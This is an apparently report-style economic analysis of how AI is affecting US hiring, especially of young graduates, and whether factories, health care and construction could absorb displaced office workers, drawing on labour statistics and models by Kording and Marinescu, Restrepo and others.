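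Massenkoff and McCrory's results for young people are closer to the payroll findings. Each month, about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate has held steady. The rate at which they start jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release. That fall is only just statistically significant, and people over 25 show no such drop. Massenkoff and McCrory add that survey records of job changes can be unreliable.

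### The national figures and the layoff counts

The US unemployment rate was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, describes a weaker labour market than that rate suggests. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell only because the labour force shrank, by 178,000 people in the month and by a million over the year. People leave the labour force for many reasons, including retirement, so this decline doesn't measure AI's effect, but it does mean that unemployment can be low while fewer people are working.

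Goldman Sachs economists have counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports the bank's estimate that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its normal trend would imply. Neither number covers all the jobs AI has destroyed or created, so the difference between them is not AI's net effect. The bank's model put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. Over a year that would be 132,000 jobs, less than 0.1% of US employment.

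The number of AI layoffs is also small compared with ordinary job loss. A Labor Department survey found that 7.4 million workers were displaced for any reason from 2023 to 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). That is roughly 200,000 a month, while Goldman's count of AI layoffs averages about 5,000 a month. The two sources define job loss differently, but the gap is far too large for the definitions to explain.

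The reasons employers give for job cuts may not reliably show how many jobs AI has displaced. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced job cuts, recorded 38,579 cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the thirtyfold drop reflects a few large announcements and how companies chose to explain them.

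Employers can overstate AI's role in layoffs. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or is losing customers, may look better to investors if it attributes job cuts to adopting AI. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI without having automated the work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for these roles is going to AI whether or not AI is doing the work, Lichtenberg reported. These workers did, in a sense, lose their jobs because of AI, but the work may still need doing, and some of the jobs could come back.

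Employers can also understate AI's role in job cuts, and the layoff count excludes cuts that companies make without naming AI. It also excludes hiring freezes, vacancies that managers decide not to advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. The payroll evidence suggests that most of the effect has come through reduced hiring and attrition, so the count probably understates how many people AI has affected, even if it exaggerates how many it has put out of work.

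Goldman analysts wrote in August that AI's impact was "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026). They saw weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. By late October, a Goldman memo described the effects spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), treats the net effect on jobs as still uncertain, since AI can replace workers but can also increase demand for labour by raising productivity.

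### Why the effect appears as missing hires

Hiring fewer people is a cheaper and easier way to cut jobs than dismissing staff. In an invented example, a department has 100 people, 12 of whom leave in a normal year. If AI lets it do the same work with 95, the manager can replace 7 of the 12 and dismiss nobody. Staffing falls by 5%, but openings for applicants fall by 42%. If people also worry about finding another job and only 8 leave, the manager needs to hire just 3. A small fall in the number of workers an employer wants can therefore cause a very large fall in hiring, with applicants bearing nearly all of the effect.

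This falls hardest on the young because they depend most on new openings. AI may also be able to do a larger share of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish textbook knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, from knowledge that comes with practice. New graduates mostly have textbook knowledge, which language models also learn from text. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, although this link disappears after adjusting for education.

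Natural turnover can absorb only limited job cuts. If the manager in the example wanted to run the department with 70 people next year, 12 departures would not be enough, and layoffs would follow. Companies have also historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman research described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank expects the present "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. The small number of AI layoffs so far is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in the next recession, or once AI agents can take over whole jobs.

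On present evidence, the typical person affected by AI is more likely to be a 23-year-old graduate who has not yet started a career than an accountant or programmer who has lost a job and needs retraining. A factory training scheme that finds its trainees through layoffs would miss these graduates, and they have no career experience to match against a factory's requirements. On the other hand, they have less to give up than a manager with a six-figure salary and a mortgage. Some will not appear to need factory work as a fallback because they have stayed in a job they took as students or gone back to university.

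Official statistics are bad at identifying people who never got into an occupation exposed to AI. The household survey assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so it doesn't assign one to a graduate who has never worked. A graduate who stops looking for work isn't counted as unemployed at all. Massenkoff and McCrory found flat unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, but the number of people who never got into those occupations could still be growing.

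### Where the affected workers went

People who lost AI-exposed jobs have had a harder time than other displaced workers. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that those displaced since 2025 took about a month longer to find a new job and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and younger ones took about three weeks longer. So although AI has mainly reduced hiring of young people, older people seem to suffer more when they lose a job. Lichtenberg reports that the bank considers it too early to break the results down by education or place. Mei's group also includes everyone who lost an exposed job for any reason, such as their employer going bankrupt.

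The results measure how long people searched, but not which occupations they ended up in. The payroll study gives limited evidence about those who kept working. The rate at which young workers switched between more and less exposed occupations did not change meaningfully, so there was no rush from offices into manual work within the sample. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in less exposed occupations grew by 10%, but those occupations include manual labour, cleaning and health care, and the growth doesn't show that the newcomers had wanted office jobs.

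No one knows how many would-be office workers have already gone into production work, or how many have tried and failed. Finding out would require records that follow people from one employer to the next, or from university into a first job, and that include their age and occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal dataset would cover all workers and be updated frequently, which no American dataset now does.

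## What does economic theory predict for physical work when AI takes over office work?

Without such records, we have to use economic models to predict what would happen if millions of people moved from offices into manual work. The simplest useful model divides the economy into two sectors. One produces things by thinking, such as accounts, software, designs and legal advice, and the other produces things with hands and equipment, such as houses, cars, meals and hospital care. People need both, often in the same purchase. A house, for example, takes an architect's drawings and a crew to pour the foundations.

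Suppose AI does much of the thinking at very low cost. Drawings, contracts and programs become plentiful, but building many more houses still takes more builders and cranes. Physical output becomes scarce relative to thinking output, so its price rises and employers in the physical sector can afford to pay more. AI has also removed many office jobs, so workers move to building sites, kitchens and factories until both sectors pay the same.

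The newcomers also push pay down. If a plant takes on twice as many people without buying machines, workers have to share the same presses and welding stations, and each extra person adds less output than the one before. Pay for manual work rises if the higher price of its output outweighs the effect of this crowding, and falls if it doesn't.

### What happens when the workforce doubles

Economists often describe a plant with a formula of this kind:

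output = equipment^0.4 × labour^0.6

The exponents here are illustrative. With these values, 10% more workers using the same equipment produce about 6% more.

Suppose a plant has 100 units of equipment and 100 workers who make 100 parts an hour. The last worker hired adds 0.6 of a part an hour. If a part sells for $50 after the cost of materials, employers competing for staff will pay about 0.6 × $50 = $30 an hour. If 100 former office workers then join, output rises to only 152 parts an hour, and the last worker adds 0.6 × (100/200)^0.4 = 0.455 of a part, worth about $22.70. The wage falls by 24%, including for the original 100 workers, because the formula is for interchangeable workers.

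For the wage to return to $30, the price of a part has to rise about 32%, to $66. If the price stays at $50 and a union contract holds the wage at $30, the plant has no reason to hire the newcomers, since each would cost more than the extra parts are worth. Crowding would then cause unemployment instead of lower pay.

More equipment would also limit the fall in wages. If the workforce doubled and the price stayed the same, doubling the equipment would restore the old wage, and increasing it by half would limit the fall to about 11%. Employers would want to invest, because with twice as many workers an extra machine would add about 52% more output than before. But plants take time to build, and the machines employers choose may need fewer people.

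The price rise is also less certain for factories than for builders or nurses. A shortage of bricklayers in Ohio raises the price of building there, but a shortage of American machinists may lead customers to buy imported parts instead. The two-sector argument for better manual pay is therefore stronger for work that has to be done locally than for manufacturing, unless tariffs or transport costs keep imports out.

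### Can people do without physical things?

Whether the price rises enough depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers swap one thing for another when relative prices change. If physical output becomes 1% more expensive relative to thinking output, and buyers reduce the ratio of physical to thinking output they buy by 0.6%, the elasticity is 0.6. Buyers then spend a larger share of their money on physical output, because they cut back by less than the price rose. Economists call two things complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

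Cheap AI raises demand for manual work if most physical output complements what AI produces. A hip operation complements a better diagnosis, for example, because a patient cannot replace the surgery with more diagnosis. But if people readily accept virtual versions of physical goods and services, AI competes with manual workers as well as office workers. A film streamed at home is closer to a substitute for a cinema ticket.

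In the example of the doubled workforce, suppose people at first spend half their money on each kind of output. For the price of physical output to rise by 32% relative to prices in general, the thinking sector must produce about 2.2 times as much as before if the elasticity is 0.6, but about four times as much if it is 2.

The formula above also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment inside the plant is exactly 1. If it is 0.6 instead, and the plant is otherwise the same at the start, doubling the workforce cuts the output added by the last worker by about 41%, and the price must rise by about 70% to compensate.

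These low values are realistic for factories. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States, but notes that they concern traditional capital, not AI. For AI, the results depend on which elasticity a model varies. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) varies the elasticity between AI and labour and finds that, before the rest of the economy adjusts, more AI lowers wages only if this elasticity exceeds about 3. Labour's share of income starts to fall once the elasticity exceeds 1, so between those two values workers earn more but receive a smaller share of income.

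### A model in which wages rise and then fall

The fullest version of the two-sector argument is *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), by Kording, a neuroscientist who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist. Its central idea is that extra intelligence helps less and less when the physical means of acting on the world stay the same. Kording gave Penn Today the example of restacking a pile of books. A cleverer person might do it faster, but never faster than hands can move.

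Kording and Marinescu define physical work broadly enough to include surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court, because the worker has to be there in person. They put 30% of US workers in the physical sector, the share whose jobs require using their feet or legs, and note that manual occupations employ 44%. So workers who move into the physical sector in their model could be taking jobs in schools or hospitals, and the model has no separate figure for factories.

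In their baseline, Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity at 0.6 both between the two sectors and between workers and equipment in physical work. With those values, the wage rises only if total output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers. If the share of people in physical work went from 30% to 60%, total output would have to more than double for pay to rise.

Wages hold up at first because AI adds a great deal of thinking output and few people have had to move into physical work. Later, the gains from AI shrink while office workers keep arriving, and wages fall. The table shows how this path changes with the assumptions. In every row, workers move into physical work as AI takes over thinking tasks.

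| Assumption | Path of wages |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a fixed amount of AI and equipment | Rise, then fall |
| Harder to replace physical output with thinking output (elasticity 0.5) | End higher than without automation |
| Easier to replace it (elasticity 0.9) | End much lower than without automation |
| Physical output has a larger weight in the economy (0.35 instead of 0.20) | Rise throughout |
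| Twice as much physical equipment | Rise faster at first and reach a higher peak |
| AI capacity doubles every 6 months while AI takes over all thinking work in 5 years | Rise quickly, then level off |
| AI capacity doubles every 24 months | Rise more slowly, without a fall |
| AI capacity doubles every 24 months, and the two outputs are substitutes (elasticity 1.33) | Fall before AI has taken over all thinking work, then rise slowly |

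Manual workers therefore do best when people value physical things highly and cannot replace them with virtual ones, and when employers keep adding both AI and equipment. They do worst when AI replaces office workers without adding much output, equipment stays scarce, and buyers accept virtual substitutes. The number of manual workers can grow sharply in both cases, with pay rising in the first and falling in the second.

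Kording and Marinescu chose two of the baseline path's settings, the weight of physical output in the economy and the weight of equipment within physical work, so that the path would rise and then fall. It is therefore not a forecast. They also acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between the two sectors. They take their figure of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. That is only an analogy, and in the table, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.9 turns a gain into a heavy loss.

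Their evidence for saturation is suggestive at best. It includes a US survey from late 2024 in which reported time savings from generative AI came to 1.4% across the whole workforce. But slow adoption would produce the same small number, and AI agents can now finish far longer tasks than the chatbots of 2024 could. If extra intelligence turned out to be more useful than Kording and Marinescu expect, total output would grow faster and manual workers' pay would be better protected against crowding.

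In the version of the model with equal elasticities, automation can lower wages only if the share of people in thinking work falls, so a fall in that share would be a warning sign. Kording and Marinescu interpret the US evidence available in 2025 as showing little change in the share of people in physical work, or even a decline, because firms that did not use AI grew more slowly. On their account, workers had not begun crowding into physical work.

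### Skills, and the cost of a machine that does the same work

Kording and Marinescu assume that workers can move freely between sectors and are all equally able. They name both assumptions as limitations, because laid-off people may need time to find jobs and learn new skills. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into groups, and its results are less even. Pay falls during the transition for workers whom AI can replace, while people whom employers need both to use AI and to build it benefit from both kinds of demand.

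*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also separates workers by skill. It considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. That includes physical work, since computers could control machines. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, whose output can stay fixed while everything else expands. Bottleneck work includes, for example, producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, and delivery. Hospitality, crafts and live entertainment may be supplementary. As computing power grows, it becomes worthwhile to automate all bottleneck work, because any part left only to people would limit growth. People can still do such work alongside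 the machines, but they no longer set its price.

In Restrepo's model, their pay then depends on what it costs a machine to do the same work. If computing and energy worth $12 (an invented figure) could replace an hour of an assembler's labour, no employer would pay an equally productive assembler much more than $12, however rich the economy had become.

Jobs that only people do pay even less than this ceiling. Restrepo argues that so many people can already do this work that their wages are too low to justify spending computing power on it. A displaced worker may therefore find a job that is safe from automation because it pays badly.

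Before AI reaches that point, manual workers with scarce skills could be very well paid. Restrepo describes a transition in which computing power is plentiful and each new AI capability spreads as soon as it works. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn large premiums, because everyone else's output depends on them. Their pay drops suddenly once AI can do the last of those tasks. If computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and pay changes gradually too.

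The premium lasts in Restrepo's model partly because workers cannot retrain to move from one group to another. Kording and Marinescu instead assume that anyone can switch at once, and they predict crowding. Factories have jobs that fit each assumption. Electricians need years of training, which protects their wages, but newcomers can learn a line job in weeks. So the same plant could have too few skilled technicians and too many people wanting assembly work.

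Restrepo also proves that, under the model's assumptions, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A small representative group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient market they must earn at least as much as they would there. This result applies only to total wages, so individual groups can still lose badly.

The guarantee also weakens when production needs other scarce resources, such as land and energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AGI would help expand their supply.

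### When AI directs the manual workers

In Davidson and Hadshar's phase of mass manual labour, AI would link the two sectors more directly by coaching workers through their tasks. They guess that the manual workforce would double, as it does in the worked example, where crowding cut the wage by 24%.

Coaching could make up for that. A single plant selling at a fixed price would need coaching to raise every worker's output by about 32%. But if all employers used it, physical output would become more plentiful and its price would fall. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between the sectors, and no office jobs for people to return to, better coaching raises manual workers' real pay only if physical output takes more than 40% of all spending. Cheap AI would make that condition easier to meet, because people would spend a growing share of their money on things AI had not made cheap.

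AI direction might also change who can do the work. If a headset could guide a beginner through a repair that used to take years to learn, a former analyst would need much less training to be useful in a factory. But the headset would also remove the scarcity that supports technicians' wages. Davidson and Hadshar's uncertainty about pay is reasonable because AI direction makes each manual worker both more productive and easier to replace.

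How long such a phase would last depends on robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that robots will proliferate once AI can do people's cognitive work. Binder infers from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Equipment would then no longer be scarce, but this would raise the pay of workers crowded into manual jobs only if the equipment needed people to run it. If robots can do the whole job, Restrepo's ceiling applies to manual work too.

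### Who buys the extra output?

The models so far take for granted that someone buys whatever the economy produces. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, several identical firms sell to customers who include one another's workers. A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps the whole saving in wages, but most of the sales lost when those people cut their spending fall on its rivals. The loss in sales per displaced worker is:

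lost sales = share of income spent in the sector × (1 − share of income replaced) × old wage

Under the paper's illustrative values, a worker who earned $60,000 spent half of that income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the lost income. The sector therefore loses 0.5 × 0.7 × $60,000 = $21,000 in sales a year. If the AI costs 30% of the old wage, the firm saves $42,000. With ten firms in the sector, each bears only $2,100 of the lost sales.

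Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also include the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises with each task. With these values and many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits. Each firm would do this even if it foresaw the result, because holding back would not stop the others.

The loss in sales depends heavily on what the fallback job pays. If the same worker found factory work at $45,000, or 75% of the old income, lost sales would drop to $7,500. A worker who found no job and received no support would reduce the sector's sales by $30,000. Low factory pay could therefore reduce demand for factory goods, since people who have taken a pay cut put off buying cars and furniture.

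In this model, lower wages can discourage some automation by making it less profitable to replace people, but they do not solve the problem because each firm still ignores the sales its rivals lose. Retraining helps to the extent that it raises pay in the next job. Of the policies the paper examines, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the firms' incentives.

The size of the effect depends on what the owners do with their gains. The basic version makes the extreme assumption that they spend nothing in the sector. With the values above, the problem would disappear if they spent half of the savings there. If they buy houses, cars and new factories, the money returns as demand for physical work. If they buy online services or other countries' goods, much less reaches American manual workers. The model also has only one sector and one period, so it can't show laid-off office workers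 moving into a growing manual sector, or governments and central banks supporting spending.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe how the outcome could be better. Building data centres and power plants for AI creates skilled jobs, some of which could pay more than the ones AI eliminates. If displaced workers on average ended up earning more than before, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little instead of too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this will happen, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

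## How many factory jobs are open to newcomers?

American factories hire about 300,000 people a month, but nearly as many leave, so the total number of factory jobs grows slowly. In October 2026 manufacturers employed 12.68 million people, about 8% of all US employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Of these, 8.76 million, or 69%, were production workers.

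A separate monthly survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), counted 580,000 manufacturing job openings on the last working day of July 2026. During that month, manufacturers hired 288,000 people, while 180,000 quit, 88,000 were laid off or dismissed, and 18,000 left for other reasons, such as retirement. Factories therefore gained only about 2,000 workers over the month.

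The survey counts a job as open only if it already exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside, so jobs that a plant hopes to add next year are left out. It also leaves out jobs that factories fill through temporary-work agencies, because it counts those workers under the agency. Some beginners get into factories that way, so the count misses some of the easiest jobs to enter. But the survey doesn't separate production work from office work, and some of the 580,000 openings are for accountants and engineers.

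### Who got the new jobs in 2026

Manufacturing employment hit a low of 12.58 million in December 2025 and rose by 101,000 over the next ten months. *November Jobs Report* (Smith, 2026) reports another 13,000 jobs in November. With small revisions to earlier months, the gain from the low to November is about 117,000 jobs, or 0.9%.

The economist Menzie Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, gives reasons to doubt that manufacturing employment has recovered much. ADP's payroll records show it as essentially flat, and even the official figures show very little recovery among blue-collar workers.

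The ADP comparison is the weaker of the two because ADP's clients may not represent the whole economy. But the official figures are provisional, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects them once a year against nearly complete tax records.

Chinn's point about blue-collar workers doesn't depend on the ADP data. Between October 2025 and October 2026, manufacturers added 78,000 jobs, but the number of production workers fell by 34,000 while the number of other staff rose by about 112,000. Production jobs rose by 40,000 in durable goods, which include metal products, machinery and vehicles, but fell by 74,000 in nondurable goods such as food, clothing and paper. Some of the new non-production jobs may have been in administration or sales, which would suit a displaced office worker better than assembly-line work.

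Plants needed more production labour over that year, and they got it from their existing workers. The average production worker's week grew from 41.1 to 41.8 hours, with overtime rising from 3.7 to 4.1 hours. Total hours rose by 1.3% even though the number of workers fell. The longer week supplied as much labour as roughly 150,000 extra workers would have. Little of the extra work has gone to newcomers so far, but hiring may follow if orders hold up. Employers often lengthen shifts before they hire, because overtime is easy to stop and needs no training.

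### How short of workers are factories?

Farley's figure of 600,000 missing factory workers is close to the 580,000 openings manufacturers had in July 2026, but they had only 428,000 in July 2025, a month after he posted his figure. A count of openings also overstates a shortage, because normal turnover leaves some jobs empty while employers look for replacements.

Comparing openings with hires gives a rough estimate of how many openings are due to unusual difficulty in hiring. In July, factories had 2.0 openings for every hire, which suggests that a typical post took about two months to fill. Across all US employers the ratio was 1.4. If factories had filled posts as fast as the average employer, they would have had about 415,000 openings, so their extra difficulty in hiring accounts for about 165,000. The same calculation for June gives only about 50,000. July's figure is preliminary and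 reflects a one-month jump of 79,000 openings, nearly all in durable goods. On this measure, the shortage is real but much smaller than 600,000.

Employers who badly need workers usually offer higher pay, so wages are another test of demand. Production workers in manufacturing earned an average of $30.43 an hour in October 2026, 3.8% more than a year earlier, while pay for comparable workers across the private sector rose 3.3%. Within manufacturing, hourly pay rose 4.3% in durable goods, which had three quarters of the openings, but only 2.2% in nondurable goods. Makers of machinery and vehicles seem to be competing for workers, while food and clothing factories do not. Factory production workers still earn 7% less an hour than the private-sector average of $32.75 for non-supervisory workers. That gap should be closing faster if factories were badly short of all kinds of staff.

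The openings survey doesn't record occupations, so it can't show how many unfilled jobs are for technicians and how many are for line workers. In October 2026, 2.3% of people in installation, maintenance and repair occupations were unemployed, compared with 3.6% of people in production occupations and 3.9% of the whole labour force. This suggests that people who can repair machines are scarce, while people who operate them are about as easy to find as workers in general. These rates cover all industries, and production workers may live far from the plants that need them, so there could still be local shortages of line workers. But the rates are consistent with Farley's complaints about skilled trades.

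The other widely quoted shortage is a projection for the decade from 2024 to 2033. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, the training arm of the main US manufacturers' association, projected that factories would need 3.8 million new workers over that period and that 1.9 million of those jobs could go unfilled. The 3.8 million includes about 2.8 million openings from retirements, 760,000 from growth in the industry, and 230,000 from recent federal laws on chips, clean energy and infrastructure.

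The retirement figure looks plausible, if a little high. It implies 280,000 retirements a year. Between April and July 2026, about 19,000 people a month left factories through retirement, death, disability or transfer, a rate of roughly 230,000 a year. Some employers may record retirements as ordinary resignations, which would narrow the gap.

The growth figures look much less plausible. They add up to nearly a million extra jobs in ten years, but manufacturing employment fell through 2024 and 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says America’s in a ‘manufacturing renaissance’*). The official projection is for only 72,100 more manufacturing jobs by 2035.

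The 1.9 million unfilled posts are the most doubtful part of the projection. If 190,000 posts a year had gone unfilled and stayed open since the start of 2024, they would have added almost half a million openings by July 2026. Total openings that month were 580,000, and most of those came from ordinary turnover. Employers may have given up on some hard-to-fill posts or bought machines instead. That would be a real loss to the factory, but it would leave no job for a displaced worker. The projection's sponsors also have an interest in a large number, because manufacturers gain from public spending on training.

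Even if the full estimate of 3.8 million new workers over ten years is right, it comes to 380,000 a year, and factories already hire that many people in less than six weeks.

### What tariffs and new plants have added

In June 2026, Bessent told senators that the country was having a "manufacturing renaissance". He cited about 90,000 construction jobs tied to factories, new John Deere sites in Indiana and North Carolina, and a 50% expansion of Boeing's plant in Charleston, South Carolina, which he said would create 1,000 well-paid manufacturing jobs. Most of the 90,000 construction workers will presumably move on when the buildings are finished. The Boeing project is a very large expansion by one of the country's biggest manufacturers, yet it would add only about as many jobs as there are in one or two big hospital departments.

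Lichtenberg also reports that trade groups have counted more than 130 semiconductor-related projects, worth over $600 billion, since 2020. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components employed 376,800 people in October 2026, 7,300 more than a year earlier. Many of the announced plants have not opened yet, so more jobs should follow. But chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world and employ few people per dollar invested, so investment totals are a poor guide to hiring.

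It's hard to tell how many jobs tariffs have created, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Trump announced the broad tariffs in April 2025, and manufacturing employment kept falling until December. The gains in 2026 may be a delayed effect, since companies need time to move production. But the gains also coincide with a boom in building data centres and with tax rules that let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

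The pattern across industries suggests that tariffs are not the main cause of the growth in factory jobs. Clothing, textiles and furniture have lost many American jobs to imports, so they should be among the industries that tariffs help most. But in the year to October 2026, employment fell by 6,900 (9%) in clothing, 3,900 in textile mills and 8,300 in furniture. It grew in metal products (by 29,900), machinery (19,400), electrical equipment (18,600), computers and electronics (17,600), and vehicles, aircraft and other transport equipment (38,500). Several of these industries supply data centres and power grids. Makers of cars and car parts added only 9,900 of the transport equipment jobs.

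Steel and aluminium makers, which tariffs protect heavily, are a partial exception. Primary metals gained 11,000 jobs, or 3%. But tariffs also raise the price of metal for the factories that buy it. Metal products, machinery and transport equipment together employ 4.3 million people, compared with 374,000 in primary metals. If higher metal prices eliminated a quarter of one percent of the jobs in these industries, that would roughly cancel the gain. These industries still grew in 2026, so other demand has so far outweighed any such effect.

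Official projections show production occupations shrinking slightly by 2035, and Lichtenberg notes that manufacturing's share of total employment is still slowly falling. The 117,000 jobs added in eleven months already exceed the gain projected for the decade, although that comparison makes 2026 look stronger because it starts from the lowest month. The projections may turn out too low, but they would have to be far too low for factories to absorb most of the people McKinsey expects to change occupation.

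### Could factories take in displaced workers?

McKinsey's estimate of 11 million changes of occupation over about a decade comes to 1.1 million a year. At the 2026 pace, factories add about 130,000 jobs a year, enough for about 12% of those displaced workers even if they took every new job. Employing them all in factories would take 1,100 expansions a year the size of Boeing's in Charleston. The official projection implies growth of about 7,000 factory jobs a year, less than 1% of what would be needed.

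This sum understates the openings for newcomers because it counts only net growth, and newcomers can also replace people who leave. At July's average hiring rate, a factory with a steady workforce of 100 would hire about 28 people a year. Factories as a whole hired at a rate of about 3.6 million people a year from April to July 2026, so 1.1 million displaced workers would need to make up about 30% of those hires.

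The number of hires overstates how many factory jobs are open to newcomers. The survey counts as hires people an employer calls back after a layoff of more than a week, staff who transfer from another site of the same company, and temporary recruits who leave within the month. Many other hires are experienced factory workers changing employers. Suppose a machinist leaves a plant in Ohio for a better-paid job at a plant in Indiana, and the Ohio plant trains a former bookkeeper to replace them. The plants have made two hires, but only the bookkeeper is new to the industry.

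This report has no figures for how many hires are new to factory work, so the shares used here are guesses. If production workers account for the same share of hires as of jobs, factories hire about 2.5 million of them a year. If half of those already work in factories or are returning to them, about 1.25 million jobs are left for newcomers, and 1.1 million displaced workers would need almost nine in ten of them. If only a quarter are experienced, the displaced workers would need about six in ten. In either case, they would have to take most of the factory jobs open to newcomers each year.

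Office workers who lose their jobs to AI would compete with other applicants for factory openings. In October 2026, 413,000 unemployed people had last worked in manufacturing, and a plant manager would usually choose one of them over a former insurance clerk. Another 778,000 unemployed people were looking for their first job. People also move into factories from shops, restaurants and warehouses. When a plant hires a former office worker into an existing post, one of these applicants has to find something else. Hiring into existing posts can therefore help an individual, but employers have to create jobs to reduce the total number of people looking for work.

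The number of openings also depends on how willing workers are to quit. Factory workers already quit less often than others, at 1.4% a month against 2.1% for the private sector, so the industry hires more slowly. If layoffs spread, workers will hold on to their jobs, and fewer positions will open up just when more people need them.

A smaller inflow is easier to imagine. If displaced workers made up one in ten factory hires, about 360,000 a year would find factory work, roughly a third of the people changing occupation in McKinsey's estimate. Factory work would then be a significant fallback, though not the main one.

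### Where else people could go

Factories compete for workers with industries that are growing faster or hiring more. The table compares manufacturing with three of the industries people most often suggest for displaced workers, using payroll figures for October 2026 and turnover figures for July.

| Industry | Jobs | Change over the year | Openings | Hires in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 12.7 million | +78,000 | 580,000 | 288,000 |
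| Health care and social assistance | 24.0 million | +519,000 | 1,438,000 | 676,000 |
| Construction | 8.4 million | +124,000 | 326,000 | 366,000 |
| Transport, warehousing and utilities | 7.2 million | +27,000 | 316,000 | 277,000 |

Health care and social assistance added more than six times as many jobs as manufacturing. Home health care alone added 80,000, slightly more than all of America's factories. The sector can take in the most new workers, and it has kept growing, adding another 24,500 jobs in November. But newcomers can't fill all of its openings. Hospitals need licensed nurses and technicians, and the jobs that take beginners, such as caring for people at home, tend to be among the worst paid.

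Construction is a third smaller than manufacturing but hires more people each month. It has fewer openings than hires, so jobs fill quickly. Jobs in non-residential building and civil engineering rose by about 165,000 over the year, while residential construction lost about 40,000. The data-centre boom probably explains much of that growth, as Goldman's estimate of its effect on construction suggests. These jobs could disappear quickly if technology companies cut their spending, and many of them require an electrician or pipefitter.

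Transport and warehousing offer newcomers the fewest opportunities. Warehouse and trucking employment was flat over the year, and couriers accounted for most of the sector's small increase. Smith reports that the sector then lost 12,600 jobs in November. Unemployment in transport and material-moving occupations is 5.6%, well above average, so newcomers would face strong competition for jobs.

Factory pay doesn't stand out either. Production workers in factories earn less an hour than comparable workers in construction ($39.70), education and health services ($33.74), or transport and warehousing ($31.42). Because they work longer hours, they average $1,272 a week, more than in transport and warehousing ($1,175) or education and health ($1,073) but less than in construction ($1,592). These averages include experienced and highly trained workers, so beginners in all four sectors would start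 lower.

Many displaced office workers may also find another office job. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, more than three times as many as manufacturing. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that finance and professional services led openings in October, when the national openings rate reached 4.6%, up from a low of 4% in December 2025. This is evidence against the view that AI has already emptied these industries, but it's weaker than it looks, because the hiring rate held steady while openings rose, and because professional and business services include security guards, cleaners and agency workers as well as lawyers and consultants. Still, a laid-off accountant looking today would find more vacancies in offices than in factories.

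### Germany and China

Factories in other manufacturing countries don't seem to be taking in large numbers of new workers. Manufacturing employs a much larger share of people in Germany than in the United States. According to official statistics, German industrial firms with at least 50 staff employed about 5.4 million people in autumn 2025, roughly 120,000 fewer than a year before. That loss is about as large as the American gain from the December 2025 low. The car industry lost the most jobs. German employers have complained for years about a lack of skilled workers, so trained people can be in short supply while total employment shrinks, even in a country with one of the world's best-known apprenticeship systems.

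China has roughly 100 million factory workers, about eight times as many as the United States. The number has fallen since the early 2010s, although factory output has grown greatly. A country can therefore increase its share of the world's manufacturing, as China has, without offering more factory jobs. In 2016 the Chinese government forecast that ten priority industries, including robotics and electrical equipment, would be short of nearly 30 million skilled workers by 2025. Like the American projections, this was a forecast of demand for trained workers, and it came while the total number of factory jobs was falling.

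## How long will factories still need people?

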